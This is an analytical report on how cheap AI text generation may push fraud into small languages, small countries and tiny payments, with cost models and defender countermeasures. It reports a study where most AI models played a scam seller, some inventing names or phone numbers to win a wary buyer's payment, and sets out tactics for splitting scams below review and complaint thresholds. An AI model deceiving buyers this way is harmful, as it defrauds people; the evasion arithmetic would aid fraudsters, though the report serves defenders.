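# Why AI-enabled fraud moves to markets, languages and topics that few people watch, and how defenders can follow it

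## What low-attention niches are and how online fraud gets caught

Online fraud is deception over the internet for gain, such as taking payment for goods that never ship, posing as a bank on a call, or selling investments that do not exist. In a November 2025 survey of 26,453 people across the European Union by the EU Agency for Fundamental Rights, 24% said that someone had at some point tricked them, by email or instant message, into sending money, paying for something or giving up personal data. Fake sellers had deceived 35% of these victims, more than any other kind of fraudster.

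A fraudster targeting people in Slovenia used to need someone who could write believable messages in Slovene and answer the replies. AI models now do that writing for almost nothing. Cheap generation means using AI models to produce text, images, voice or conversation at a tiny fraction of the cost of human labour. It has raised a worry that fraud may now be worth the effort, and less likely to be caught, in areas that few people watch, such as small countries, small languages, obscure subjects and payments too small to dispute.

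### Fraud, spam and merely bad content

*Corruption & Environmental and Other Crime* (2026), the notes to crime statistics from the UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), defines fraud as obtaining money or another benefit, or evading a liability, by deceit or dishonest conduct. Fraud requires both the dishonesty and the benefit, regardless of the size of the loss or whether the victim notices.

Spam is about reach. Meta's *Spam* policy, which governs posts on Facebook, defines it as content meant to deceive, mislead or overwhelm people so as to raise viewership artificially. Google uses the word for attempts to deceive users or to manipulate its search systems into featuring a page. A spammer may live off advertising and take nothing from visitors but their time. Google forbids "scaled content abuse", the mass production of pages to raise search rankings rather than help people, and lists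 the use of generative AI as one example. But pages break this rule because of their purpose and lack of value, whatever tool produced them. A clumsy AI-written guide to pruning roses, published by someone who hopes gardeners will read it, is neither spam nor fraud. A surge of machine-written Slovene pages is therefore not, by itself, evidence of a surge in Slovene fraud.

Some cases are hard to classify as fraud. Fake appeals for help and fake warnings circulate in local Facebook groups across Britain, and Full Fact wrote nine fact checks on them in a single month of 2025 (*Hoax posts still rife on Facebook 18 months on*). Some posters later edit the text to add an affiliate link, which takes readers to a real company and earns the poster a small fee, according to Nation.Cymru's *Fact checkers issue warning over influx of hoax Facebook posts*. These posters deceive people and benefit from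 it, so the UN wording arguably covers them. But readers may lose nothing, so "deceptive spam" is probably the safer label.

### A free sofa, and the layers that might stop it

Suppose a scammer offers a good sofa for free on Facebook Marketplace, Facebook's classified-ads section. The scammer claims to be moving abroad and asks the taker to pay only for delivery, but the sofa doesn't exist. This is advance-fee fraud, in which the victim makes a small payment up front for something more valuable that never arrives.

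In 2024, the email-security company Proofpoint documented a similar scam involving pianos. Its *Security Brief* counted at least 125,000 messages since January of that year, most of them to students and staff at North American universities. The sender offered a free piano, often after a death in the family. Anyone who replied was referred to a "shipping company", which the same fraudster ran and which asked for payment upfront. Victims could pay by Zelle (a US bank-transfer service), Cash App, PayPal, Apple Pay or cryptocurrency. *Free Baby Grand Piano Scam* (2024), a warning from the University of California, San Francisco, puts the typical charge at $400 to $900. The scheme doesn't require AI. The sofa version differs mainly in that it starts from a public listing, so it has to get past more checks.

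**Account checks.** Malta's government IT agency, in MITA's *Security Tips* on a Marketplace courier scam, tells users to be wary of accounts only weeks or months old. Account age is a weak signal for a platform, because honest newcomers have new accounts too. Posting volume is a stronger signal. Meta's spam rules bar people from creating accounts or posting "at very high frequencies", and allow restrictions at lower frequencies if the posts repeat themselves or the account looks inauthentic. A scammer who lists one sofa in one town from one account doesn't trigger these rules. Advertiser verification, the identity check that Taiwan requires before a platform runs an advertiser's ads, doesn't help either, because Marketplace listings are free and have no advertiser. Meta internally calls such unpaid scams "organic". A December 2024 Meta presentation estimated 22 billion organic scam attempts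 a day, compared with 15 billion views of scam ads, according to Reuters stories collected on the Pulitzer Prizes' *Jeff Horwitz and Engen Tham of Reuters* page.

**Automated classifiers.** A classifier is a program that scores a post by how closely it resembles past violations. In *How technology helps prioritize review* (2022), Meta wrote that its technology is good at catching repeated violations and improves through the labels that human reviewers attach to cases. A scam that appears once, in a language with few reviewers, is harder to catch because it doesn't repeat and the classifier has few labels to learn from.

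The written rules matter as much as the software. The giveaway and advance-fee clauses in Meta's *Fraud, Scams, and Deceptive Practices* concern false promises of money, and neither mentions furniture. The policy's general rationale covers a false promise of a sofa, but a classifier trained on the specific clauses may miss it. A similar gap appeared when Singapore's police gave Meta 146 examples of scams aimed at Singaporeans, and Meta's staff found that only 23% broke the letter of its policies. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes the company starting to use more capable models for enforcement. These should read Slovene far better than earlier models, but they won't fix a rule that leaves out furniture.

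**Human review.** Cases that software can't settle go to human reviewers. Meta ranks these cases by severity (how much harm could follow), virality (how fast the post is spreading) and the likelihood that the post breaks a rule. A fraudulent furniture listing that sixty people in one town will see ranks low on the first two, and on the third it is hard to tell apart from honest listings. This ranking is sensible if the aim is to prevent the most harm per reviewer-hour, but it also means that a thousand different fraudulent listings in a thousand towns can each stay near the bottom. Meta also routes cases to reviewers who can read the language, so a language with too few reviewers has a slower queue or none.

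**User reports.** In *Marketplace safety*, Meta promises that Facebook will review whatever people report. But a fraudulent listing looks fine until the item fails to arrive, so the person best placed to report it has usually paid already. Reporting may not achieve much either. In 2023, Meta's safety staff estimated that users filed about 100,000 valid reports a week of fraudsters messaging them, and that the company ignored or wrongly rejected 96%. Meta has since cited a 50% fall in user reports of scams over a year, according to Carrier Management (2025), but fewer reports could also mean that people have stopped bothering.

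Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that reviews platforms' decisions under the EU's Digital Services Act, disagreed with the platform in 36 of 45 cases where reported scam content had been left up, according to its *Transparency Report* (2026). The sample is small and includes only decisions that someone disputed. The disputed post can be in most EU languages, but the complaint form is available in seven, which do not include Slovene.

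**Banks.** The victim now sends the delivery fee. The bank's identity checks pass because the real customer is making the payment. According to The Paypers' *EBA and ECB report flags stable fraud rates but rising losses*, European banking authorities put fraud through credit transfers at €2.2 billion in 2024. Customers bore about 85% of those losses, largely because scammers had got them to start the payment themselves. A bank can spot the receiving account if enough victims name it, but it has little evidence when the account receives only one or two modest transfers and nobody complains. VCU (2023), a university warning about the same piano trick, noted that people who fell for it could not get their money back.

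Only 15% of the fraud victims in the EU survey had gone to the police. UNODC warns that such under-reporting rules out using police figures to measure how much crime there is, though they can still help track trends. Police also struggle when fraud crosses borders. After a hijacked Facebook account drew a Canadian recruiter's colleagues into a crypto scam, an Edmonton investigator helped trace C$65,000 to Nigerian bank accounts that Canadian police could not act against. Investigators seem unlikely to go that far for a loss as small as a delivery fee.

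**Regulators.** Under the Digital Services Act, platforms operating in the EU must reduce the risks from fraudulent content, offer easy ways to report scams and remove scammers. Enforcing these duties requires someone to collect evidence. *Sponsored by Scammers*, from the European consumers' federation BEUC, for example, is based on work by 13 national organisations in 13 countries. Pressure from regulators also affects where platforms act. In October 2024, according to documents in the Pulitzer Prizes collection, Meta's executives presented Mark Zuckerberg with a plan to concentrate on countries where they feared regulatory action soon. Meta disputes that it acts only when forced, and says that it set its toughest targets for the countries with the most scam activity. On either account, a country with few scams in total and a regulator that applies little pressure would be a low priority.

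### What makes a niche low-attention

A low-attention niche is a market, language, topic or transaction size that gets little checking and few complaints relative to the number of people exposed. Checking, complaints and exposure can all be measured, at least in principle.

- **Review effort per exposure** is the reviewing done in a niche (moderators, or hours) divided by the posts, views or messages there.
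- **Complaints per victim** is the number of complaints divided by the number of people defrauded, whether they complained or not.

The second ratio can badly distort the picture. In the EU survey, 39% of people in Luxembourg had been victims and 21% of those victims had told the police. In Romania the figures were 11% and 6%. Per thousand people, that makes about 82 who had reported a fraud to the police in Luxembourg and 7 in Romania. Someone with only the reports would conclude that Luxembourg had twelve times the problem, when it had three and a half times the victims. (The survey averaged about 220 victims per country, so these are rough numbers.)

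Four kinds of niche are obvious candidates for low attention. A small country may have a thinly staffed regulator and little influence over a foreign platform. A small language may have no moderators. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* calculated from platforms' 2023 and 2024 disclosures under the Digital Services Act that about 16 million EU users of X, formerly Twitter, lived in countries whose national language had none. An obscure topic, such as a rare illness or a discontinued machine part, draws few readers who could recognise a false page. A tiny transaction, like the sofa's delivery fee, may cost more to pursue than it is worth, which partly explains why people don't report it.

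These are only candidates, because small languages are not always neglected. Hungarian is not a large language, but Hungarian victims were the most likely in the EU to tell an organisation about the fraud (65%). X had more moderators per post in Bulgarian than in English.

A niche can hold hundreds of millions of people and still get little attention for its size, because the effort spent watching it need not grow with its audience. On X, Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic each had 7% to 9% as many moderators as English for the same amount of content. Most platforms spend the most where they have the most users, according to Tech Policy Press' *How Measurement Can Fix Content Moderation's Language Equity Gap*, but user numbers alone would not explain so large a gap for Spanish. Revenue is a likelier explanation. *Think Outside the Data* (2025), a paper on moderation in low-resource languages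 (those with little digital text or labelled data for training AI, however many people speak them), argues that companies often lack the financial incentive to invest in moderation for the Global South. Niches also include the long tail, the many small markets and topics that each draw few people but together draw many. A thousand sofa listings with sixty viewers each reach as many people as one listing with sixty thousand, but only the single listing would look viral.

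### Displacement, expansion and migration

Fraud can increase in a niche for two reasons. *Displacement* is fraud that moves there because enforcement rose where it was before. *Expansion* is new fraud in a niche with no matching fall elsewhere. *Migration* is a rise, for either reason, in the share of fraud in low-attention niches.

Suppose a well-watched market has 100 scams a month and a niche has 10. If the market falls to 40 after a crackdown while the niche rises to 70, the total is still 110, which suggests displacement. If the market stays at 100 while the niche rises to 70, fraud has expanded by 60 scams a month. The niche's share rises from 9% to 64% in the first case and to 41% in the second. It would also rise to 20% if the market fell to 40 and the niche stayed at 10, which would not be migration. Telling these cases apart requires counts from both places over the same period,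 not just shares, and some idea of whether detection changed in either.

Real data are rarely this complete. In the second half of 2024, a special Meta team cut scams and other banned ads from 19% to 9% of the company's advertising revenue from China. Meta then disbanded the team, which it says was always temporary, and by mid-2025 the figure was back to about 16%. Enforcement worked, and the ads returned when it eased, but we would need figures for other countries in the same months to tell whether the missing ads had moved elsewhere. Outsiders can rarely check because, as Platformer's *Meta has a scam problem* points out, no platform publishes the prevalence of scams (the share of all content or transactions that is fraudulent, whether or not it is detected).

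### The claim in two parts

The claim that AI-enabled fraud moves to places few people watch combines a point about cost with a point about risk.

Before approaching anyone in a niche, a fraudster has to spend money on things like translation, a plausible story, pictures and local detail. Generative AI lowers this setup cost, so an audience that could never have repaid it may become profitable, depending on how many people would pay and how much. *Scam GPT* (Swartz, Marwick and Larson, 2025), a primer on the automation of fraud, starts from the premise that generative AI makes scamming easier, faster and more accessible. But this is true in English too, so by itself it predicts more fraud everywhere, with growth in the niches due partly to how little fraud they had before.

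Uneven detection makes niches less risky for fraudsters. If the detection rate, the share of fraudulent activity that defenders find and stop, is lower in Slovene than in English, a fraudster who can work equally well in both should choose Slovene, other things being equal. This incentive doesn't depend on AI, since Spanish-speaking fraudsters could have exploited limited Spanish moderation long before chatbots existed.

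Other things are often not equal, though, and the most serious doubt concerns cash-out, the step that turns a successful deception into money the fraudster can keep. A language model can write the Slovene listing, but it can't supply a Slovene bank account. If accounts and couriers are the scarce input, easier text generation may change less than the claim implies. The data could also support one part of the claim without the other. If scams grew at the same pace in Slovene and in English, that would fit the point about cost but wouldn't support the point about risk. Evidence for the point about risk would be fraud growing faster where detection is weaker, among niches that cost about the same to enter.

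## What a scam costs to run, before and after cheap generation

The cost part of the claim is easier to check because much of it is arithmetic. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, did the groundwork about a decade before chatbots could carry on a conversation with a scam victim. He asked why so many people ignore security advice and come to no harm, and the answer depended on what each attempt costs the fraudster.

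### When it pays to approach everyone

Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* (2012) divides the people a fraudster might approach into two groups. Viable targets hand over money if the fraudster goes through with the scam, and each brings a net gain of G. An attempt on anyone else brings in nothing and costs the fraudster C. Victim density, d, is the viable share of the people approached.

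If the fraudster approaches N people, dN of them bring in G each and the other (1 − d)N cost C each. The profit is

N × (dG − (1 − d)C)

and it is above zero only when

d > C / (G + C).

If 1% of people are viable targets, the fraudster wastes 99 attempts for every success, so each success has to bring in more than 99 times the cost of a wasted attempt. A scam that collects a $70 fee and takes $2 of labour per conversation breaks even if about one person in 35 pays.

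Herley counts an attempt only once somebody replies and a person has to write back, because sending one more email is nearly free. This explains the puzzle in his title, "Why Do Nigerian Scammers Say They Are from Nigeria?" Of the scam emails that one website had catalogued, 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and another 34% named some other West African country. Most people who would answer a more plausible email would recognize the scam before they paid, after using up hours of the scammer's time. An absurd story about a country famous for the trick keeps them from replying. The scammer also loses some real victims this way, but still makes more money overall.

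That reasoning weakens as C falls. A scammer who can answer replies for a cent or two has little reason to put people off, because a plausible email brings in more victims and the extra time-wasters add little cost. Herley didn't predict this, but it follows from the formula.

In an earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), Herley distinguished attacks whose cost hardly depends on the number of people attacked from attacks that take effort for each person. The second kind reach far fewer people, so they are profitable only if the fraudster can pick out targets worth much more than average. Such targets are rare. Herley notes that fewer than 2% of Americans have above-average wealth. The free-sofa scam used to be a bad business because it needs a conversation with each taker and earns only a delivery fee.

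### Why thinly spread victims mostly escaped

A fraudster who can't profit from approaching everyone may still profit from approaching only the most promising people. In Herley's model, the fraudster ranks people by some visible sign of promise, such as living in a wealthy area, and works down the list. The same formula applies to the next few names, and the fraudster continues as long as more than C/(G + C) of them are viable. How far down the list the fraudster gets depends on how good the ranking is and how common viable victims were to begin with.

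Herley works through a case where the gain is nine times the cost and the ranking is fairly good, meaning that it puts a random viable person above a random non-viable one 90% of the time. If 100,000 people in a population of a million are viable, the most profitable plan is to approach about 246,000 people, which catches 81,800 victims. If only 10,000 are viable, the most profitable plan is to approach about 16,000, which catches 3,400. Viable people are ten times rarer in the second case, but the catch is 24 times smaller because the fraudster also stops sooner. Each stretch of the ranked list holds about a tenth as many viable people, so only the top of the list is worth approaching, and most viable people are never contacted.

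The drop is much steeper at lower densities. With the same ranking and a gain of 100 times the cost, going from one viable person in 100,000 to one in a million cuts the number of victims about a thousandfold.

Herley concludes that people are safer when different scams work on different people. Suppose one scam would work on everyone in a group, and the fraudster's best plan catches 34% of them. If covering the group instead takes 20 scams, each of which would work on a different twentieth of it, the share caught falls to about 2%.

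This argument implies safety for only part of the long tail. Herley's 20 groups are 20 kinds of victim mixed into the same large population, and obscure topics work the same way. The owners of a discontinued bread machine, for example, are hard to find unless they gather in a forum. In a small country, however, victims can be as dense as in a large one. If Slovenes are as likely as Germans to pay for the delivery of a sofa that doesn't exist, the formula gives the same profit per person approached in both countries, so it gives a fraudster no reason to avoid Slovenia.

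### Costs that don't shrink with the audience

What the formula leaves out is the setup cost. Florêncio and Herley, in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011), put it back in. For them, the expected gain from a campaign is

(1 − P) × (each person's chance of falling for it × the gain from that person, added up over everyone approached) − the cost of reaching them all

where P is the chance that a bank or some other service stops the fraud. The cost at the end need not shrink in step with the audience. A spammer might reach 350 million people for $100, they write, but can't reach 3.5 million for $1.

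An attack can therefore work on many people and still lose money. About 20% of users had a pet's name or a significant date as their password, and a patient thief could have got into some of those accounts. But finding out the names of a million people's pets would cost far more than the accounts would yield.

*The Work-Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) accounts for how an attacker's costs and earnings change over time. The attacker pays a large sum up front to build an exploit, a tool that uses a software flaw to break into machines, and earns less from it as users gradually install the fix. Building another exploit makes sense only once the old one stops earning enough. The model predicts that mass attackers will use one flaw per version of a program, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit, and be slow to take up new ones. Allodi and colleagues report that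 two million attack signatures from the security company Symantec fit these predictions. Earlier work they cite found that mass attacks used only about 100 of the 50,000 flaws in public databases.

A scammer with a working English script is in a similar position. Moving to Slovene means paying for a translation, a plausible local courier and someone to answer questions while the English script still makes money. By this reasoning, the scammer stays with English until English-speaking victims grow wary or platforms catch on, then moves to whichever market is cheapest to enter. This is only an analogy, since Symantec's data cover software, not scams. But it suggests that a lower setup cost would make the scammer move sooner, even if nothing changed in the English market.

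In *LLMs unlock new paths to monetizing exploits*, Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2025) value an attack as the profit per victim times the number of victims, minus the up-front cost of finding the flaw and building the exploit. A program with 10,000 users is probably cheaper to break into than one with 10 million, but not a thousand times cheaper, so attackers went after popular programs even though they were better defended. A language model that can find thousands of easy flaws in obscure programs cuts the up-front cost and makes those programs worth attacking. The model's mistakes matter little, because if 10% of attempts fail on an imaginary flaw, the attacker loses only about 10% of the value.

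This was a forecast supported by some demonstrations, and Carlini and colleagues thought some of the attacks were still too expensive to run widely. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (Guo, Potter and colleagues, 2025) reviewed the field and found that most AI-driven attacks on software existed only in research settings, while AI-driven attacks on people, such as phishing and deepfakes, were already happening on a large scale. So if cheap generation does open up the long tail, the effect seems likely to appear early in fraud. But large scale doesn't show that fraud has reached the long tail, because millions of AI-written phishing emails could all be going to the same few big markets.

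### What a conversation costs now

*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) directly measures the conversational part of the free-sofa scam. Squire had ten current AI models play a Facebook Marketplace seller who offers free patio furniture and asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance, or half now and half on arrival. The instructions described the scheme plainly, without using the word "scam" or any trick to get around the models' safety training.

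The same model also played the buyer, using one of four personas. One buyer saw nothing odd in a delivery fee. Another wanted a settled plan and a delivery date before paying. A cautious buyer disliked paying in advance but could be reassured, for example by splitting the payment. A guarded buyer wanted evidence that the seller was a real person who could be found again if things went wrong. Each model held 30 conversations with each persona, for a total of 1,200, and Squire scored every conversation by what happened to the buyer's money. Human coders checked a sample of the labels and mostly agreed with them.

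In 737 conversations (61%) the buyer paid in advance, usually by the third turn. Eight of the ten models played the seller in nearly every conversation. xAI's Grok refused all 120 of its conversations, and Meta's Muse stopped in almost half of its conversations to warn the buyer. The guarded buyer paid in 21% of the conversations that went ahead, compared with 87% to 92% for the other three buyers. Some models got past the guarded buyer by making up a name or a phone number. Moonshot's Kimi gave that buyer a made-up number in 16 conversations, and the buyer paid in all 16. In 133 conversations the model took the money after its own text had identified the exchange as a possible scam.

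The 61% doesn't estimate how many real people would pay, because Squire wrote the buyers to be persuadable and their instructions mentioned a simulation. One model played both sides, so a high score could mean a skilled seller or a gullible buyer. The study covered one scam at one price in one American city, in English, so we can't infer from it how well the same models would do in Slovene. It does show that ordinary models will do this work. Since a fraudster can choose the model that refuses least, the average across all ten matters less than the several that hardly ever refused.

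Generating both sides of all 1,200 conversations cost $18.12, or about 1.5 cents per conversation. At that cost and a fee of $70, the break-even density is 0.015/70, or about one payer in 4,700 conversations. It was one in 35 when each conversation took $2 of labour.

The 1.5 cents could be too high or too low. A scammer would pay only for the seller's half, which came to under half a cent per successful payment for four of the cheaper models. But the average includes conversations that ended with an immediate refusal, and real people hesitate, ask questions and come back days later. Even if a real conversation cost ten times as much, break-even would be around one in 470. All of these figures cover only token costs, the fee for running the model.

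Cheap conversations also let more fraudsters afford a run of bad luck. Herley imagines an attack that costs $20 per attempt and succeeds once in a thousand tries on average, for a gain of $20,000. The attack breaks even on average, but there is a 37% chance of finding no victim in the first thousand attempts. The fraudster would then be $20,000 down and unable to tell whether the attack was unlucky or a bad idea. At 1.5 cents per attempt, a thousand failures cost $15, so a fraudster can try a market where nobody knows the victim density and leave if the scam doesn't work.

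In *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues studied romance-baiting, in which a scammer spends weeks building a relationship by text before steering the victim into a fake cryptocurrency investment. Between 2022 and 2025 they interviewed 145 insiders from scam compounds in Southeast Asia. Of these, 115 were low-level workers, most of them trafficked, and the others included team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists.

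In one scam division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% did the early work of finding targets and winning their trust, largely from scripts. Text generation could in principle do much of this work. All 34 insiders asked about AI from 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT every day to polish messages, draft replies and translate into languages such as Arabic, Portuguese and Italian. But none described a compound that had automated the whole trust-building stage. The main reason they gave was that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for the models.

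This is compatible with the 1.5 cents because a sofa scam takes a few short messages, while a romance scam takes weeks of chat and the model has to keep rereading the conversation. The compounds are also hardly a normal labour market, as many of the workers are there by force and in debt to their captors. The comparison dates from 2024 and 2025, and model prices have tended to fall. Gressel and colleagues expect full automation to follow. For now, their evidence suggests that AI first helped large operations that already had workers, and that the biggest savings should appear where a scam is short and earns too little to pay a person.

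The quality of AI conversation doesn't seem to be much of an obstacle for scammers. In the same study, 22 volunteers chatted for a week with two partners, one human and one secretly an AI agent. On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. 46% agreed when the AI agent asked, and 18% agreed when the human did. But the human partners were university staff with six hours of training, so experienced scammers might have done better.

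### A worked example

Suppose a fraudster can run the free-sofa scam in two places. All the figures here are invented except the 1.5 cents and the $70 fee, which come from Squire's experiment. In a small-language niche, a listing campaign brings 200 replies, and 10 of those people pay. A large market brings ten times as many replies and payers. With human labour, setup costs $1,500 in either place (translation, local research, training someone), and each conversation costs $2. With AI, setup costs $20.

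| | Niche | Large market |
|---|---|---|
| Replies | 200 | 2,000 |
| People who pay | 10 | 100 |
| Takings | $700 | $7,000 |
| Profit with human labour | −$1,200 | $1,500 |
| Profit with AI | $677 | $6,950 |

Victim density is 5% in both places, well above the one in 35 needed to cover human labour, so Herley's condition holds in both. The niche still loses money because the $300 profit on conversations doesn't cover the $1,500 setup cost. Cheap generation removes most of that fixed cost, which makes the niche worth entering. This applies Carlini and colleagues' long-tail argument about software flaws to furniture listings.

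But the large market is still worth about ten times as much as the niche. A fraudster who can run both campaigns will do so and make $7,627 in total. This is expansion, in the sense used earlier, and it raises the niche's share of victims from zero to about 9%. That rise may not last, because the large market has become more than four times as profitable and will attract new fraudsters too.

If a platform or bank shuts down the large campaign while the niche campaign runs to the end, the large one earns less than the niche's $677 only if the shutdown comes before about 10% of its run. Under human labour, a shutdown at the halfway point wiped out the large campaign's profit. With AI, the large campaign covers its costs by about the sixth reply. Enforcement therefore has to be much faster than before to make the large market unprofitable, and faster there than in the niche to make the niche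 more attractive.

Crowding could have the same effect. Florêncio and Herley point out that attackers compete for the same victims, and people who have seen a trick five times are less likely to fall for it. But in the example, density in the large market would have to drop from 5% to about 0.5% before the niche earned more, and ordinary weariness with scams probably wouldn't lower it that much. Lower costs alone should therefore lead to more fraud nearly everywhere, and a preference for niches has to come mainly from uneven detection.

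### What AI does not make cheap

In the example, a scam needs only text. Squire notes that the simulation left out a real listing, an account that survives moderation and a way to move the money. These cost about as much as they did before cheap generation.

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that workers often set up their dating and social media profiles with identities bought for $70 to $100 each. At 1.5 cents a conversation, one $70 identity costs as much as about 4,700 conversations. Most of the cost per conversation is therefore the price of the account divided by the number of conversations it lasts for.

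This changes how much moderation matters. Suppose that every account costs $70 and that a strict platform removes it after 100 conversations, while a lax one removes it after 1,000. These lifetimes are invented, and other ways of getting accounts may be cheaper. The table gives the victim density at which a $70 delivery scam breaks even.

| Cost of each conversation | Account lasts 100 conversations | Account lasts 1,000 conversations |
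|---|---|---|
| $2 (human labour) | 1 in 26 | 1 in 34 |
| 1.5 cents (AI) | 1 in 98 | 1 in 820 |

Detection was always uneven, but when scams relied on human labour, a fraudster gained little by finding a platform that was ten times slower to act, because wages far exceeded all other costs. With AI, the same difference lets the fraudster profitably target a population where victims are more than eight times rarer. Cheap generation and uneven detection therefore reinforce each other.

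Phone numbers are another expense. The made-up numbers in Squire's experiment worked because buyers could communicate only in the chat and couldn't try calling. A wary buyer in a real sale might call, and the scammer would then need a working number, preferably a local one, and a voice that speaks the language. AI can help with the voice, but someone still has to obtain the number.

The scammer then has to collect the money. In *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale*, Herley argues that this step limits much online crime. For example, thieves can steal bank passwords in bulk, but banks reverse fraudulent transfers when they discover them. The thief needs a money mule, someone who receives the transfer and sends the money on in a form that nobody can reverse. Herley says that a mule can be used only once or twice before the transfers start to bounce. That makes recruiting mules the bottleneck, and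 may explain why stolen bank logins sold for a tiny fraction of the account balances.

A delivery-fee scam is easier to cash out, because the victims send the money themselves and often can't get it back. A receiving account may last for many small payments, particularly if few people complain. But the limit on how many payments an account can take still affects the choice between markets. In the worked example, if the fraudster has a single receiving account and the bank closes it after ten payments, the takings are $700 in either market. The large market loses its tenfold advantage, and the better market is the one whose banks are slower to close accounts. This makes the case for niches much stronger than the earlier calculation did, provided that the fraudster can get an account that people in the niche are willing to pay.

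That last condition varies a lot from place to place. Zelle, one of the payment methods in Squire's experiment, can't be used to collect money from a buyer in Maribor, Slovenia. But Slovenia uses the euro, so its residents can send a bank transfer to an account in any other euro country, though a foreign account number may put some of them off. One account could then serve several small markets. A country with its own currency and payment app would need a separate arrangement, a fixed cost of the kind that cheap text was supposed to remove. Some frauds avoid this problem. Someone who cheats a marketplace out of refunds, for example, gets the money from the marketplace.

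People still do much of this work in the compounds. Gressel and colleagues found that the remaining 13% of the staff handled the final extraction of money, laundering, technical infrastructure and management. Insiders consistently said that their bosses gave the final stage to senior specialists because one mistake there could waste weeks of preparation. Some technical pieces are cheap. One trafficked worker had heard that a copy of an investment website, with its source code, cost a little over $200. Laundering is harder to buy ready-made, and a syndicate that can already do it has a large advantage over a lone fraudster with a chatbot.

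Small populations also make it harder for fraudsters to pick out likely victims, because learning what victims have in common takes examples. Herley estimates that a very good method of telling victims from non-victims might need hundreds of examples. A niche with ten victims can't supply that many, and the fewer victims there are, the better the method has to be. Herley calls this a Catch-22 and concludes that when victims make up a small enough share of the population, many attacks pose no economic threat.

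Cheap conversation partly solves this problem, because a fraudster who can afford to answer everybody has less need to choose. A script from a large market may also work in a smaller one, although details such as what Slovenes expect to pay for delivery may need local trial and error. The remaining risk is that each extra person the fraudster talks to may report the account. An account that draws reports should have a shorter life, at least where somebody reads them.

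## Why small frauds go unreviewed and unreported

A company may not review a suspicious listing, payment or account if the case is worth less than the cost of checking it, or until it receives a certain number of complaints. Small frauds go unreviewed for both reasons, and so can a large fraud if the fraudster splits it into small ones.

### What it costs to check a case

Checking a $20 payment takes about as long as checking a $2,000 one. An employee has to open the case, read the messages, look at the account's history and perhaps call the customer. If that takes ten minutes and the employee earns $30 an hour, the check costs $5 in wages for either payment.

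Let c be the cost of a check, p the share of such cases that are fraudulent, and L the loss that a check prevents when it finds a fraud. On average, checking pays for itself only when

L > c / p.

If reviewing a case costs $5 and one case in 100 is fraudulent, review breaks even when the average fraud would lose the company $500. A company with these figures has good reason to approve everything under $500 automatically. Marketplaces follow the same logic when they refund cheap purchases without asking for proof. An insurer that sent an assessor to look at every scratched suitcase would spend more on assessors than it saved on false claims.

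The threshold depends on how common fraud is among the payments checked and on which losses the company counts. If a warning sign, such as a brand-new account, picks out payments of which 10% are fraudulent, the threshold falls to $50, and the $70 delivery fee for a non-existent sofa would qualify for review. But a company may count only the losses it bears. A European bank that left out the roughly 85% of credit-transfer fraud losses that fall on customers would raise its threshold from $500 to about $3,300.

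AI can lower the cost of checking for fraud as well as the cost of committing it. If a model can read a case for five cents, the $500 threshold falls to $5. This works only when the evidence is in the file; finding out whether a free sofa exists still takes a phone call or a visit.

The formula's worst weakness is that it values each case separately. Suppose 100 people each pay $70 into accounts that one fraudster controls. Each payment is far below the $500 threshold, so nobody checks any of them, and the fraudster collects $7,000. An employee who checked the first payment and could trace the rest from it might have saved nearly all of that money. A threshold per payment protects anyone who steals in small amounts, unless the company also checks a few small cases at random or can tell which payments are connected.

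### Waiting for five reports

The second filter is the number of complaints. Suppose 2% of victims report a scam, and a platform reviews a campaign only after five reports. A campaign with 1,000 victims would receive 20 reports on average, and the chance that it gets fewer than five and escapes review is about one in 67,000.

Now suppose the scammer runs 100 separate campaigns with ten victims each. For any one of them to reach five reports, at least half of its victims have to report, when each has only a 2% chance of doing so. If the victims decide independently, the probability is

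Σ (k = 5 to 10) C(10, k) × 0.02^k × 0.98^(10−k) ≈ 0.00000074,

where C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose k people out of ten. That is about one in 1.35 million. The chance that even one of the 100 campaigns gets reviewed is about one in 13,500.

The victims still file about 20 reports in total, but these are spread across about 18 campaigns, and the other 82 get none. Only one or two campaigns get more than one report.

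A scammer doesn't have to split the campaign that finely:

| Victims per campaign | Number of campaigns | Chance that a given campaign gets five reports | Chance that at least one does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | over 99.99% | over 99.99% |
| 100 | 10 | 5% | 41% |
| 50 | 20 | 0.3% | 6% |
| 10 | 100 | 0.00007% | 0.007% |

Splitting a fraud into many small campaigns used to be expensive. At the invented setup costs in the worked example above, 100 campaigns would cost $150,000 to prepare by hand and would bring in $70,000. With AI they would cost $2,000, plus $7,000 if each one needs a new $70 account. AI therefore makes it affordable to keep each campaign below a complaint threshold, in addition to making small audiences worth approaching.

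All this assumes that the platform can't tell that the campaigns belong together. If it can, it can add up their reports, and the scammer again faces 20 reports and near-certain review. The platform doesn't need to link every campaign. If it connects 30 of the 100, it has a 72% chance of seeing at least five reports among them, and if it connects 50, it has a 97% chance. AI can give every campaign its own wording and pictures, which removes some of the easiest clues. But it can't supply 100 unconnected bank accounts, phone numbers and devices, so those are probably better things to match on.

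The assumption that victims decide independently whether to report is also doubtful. People in one small town may warn each other and all report in the same week. Splitting the fraud by town would then protect the scammer less than the table suggests.

The platform could lower the trigger to one report, which would catch about 18 of the 100 campaigns. But if one honest listing in 200 draws a mistaken report, a platform with 100,000 honest listings would also have to check 500 of those. At $5 a check, the total comes to about $2,600. The 18 campaigns take $12,600 from their victims, so the checks would be worth making if they came early enough, but the platform would be paying to prevent losses that fall on the victims.

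### Small charges on 1.3 million cards

Fraudsters knew that small frauds often go unreviewed and unreported long before they had language models. In March 2010 the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law, asked a federal court in Illinois to stop a scheme that had put more than $10 million in unauthorised charges on over 1.3 million credit and debit cards since at least 2006. Each charge was between 20 cents and $10, and most cards were charged only once, according to *Federal Trade Commission's Memorandum in Support of Its Ex Parte Motion* (2010).

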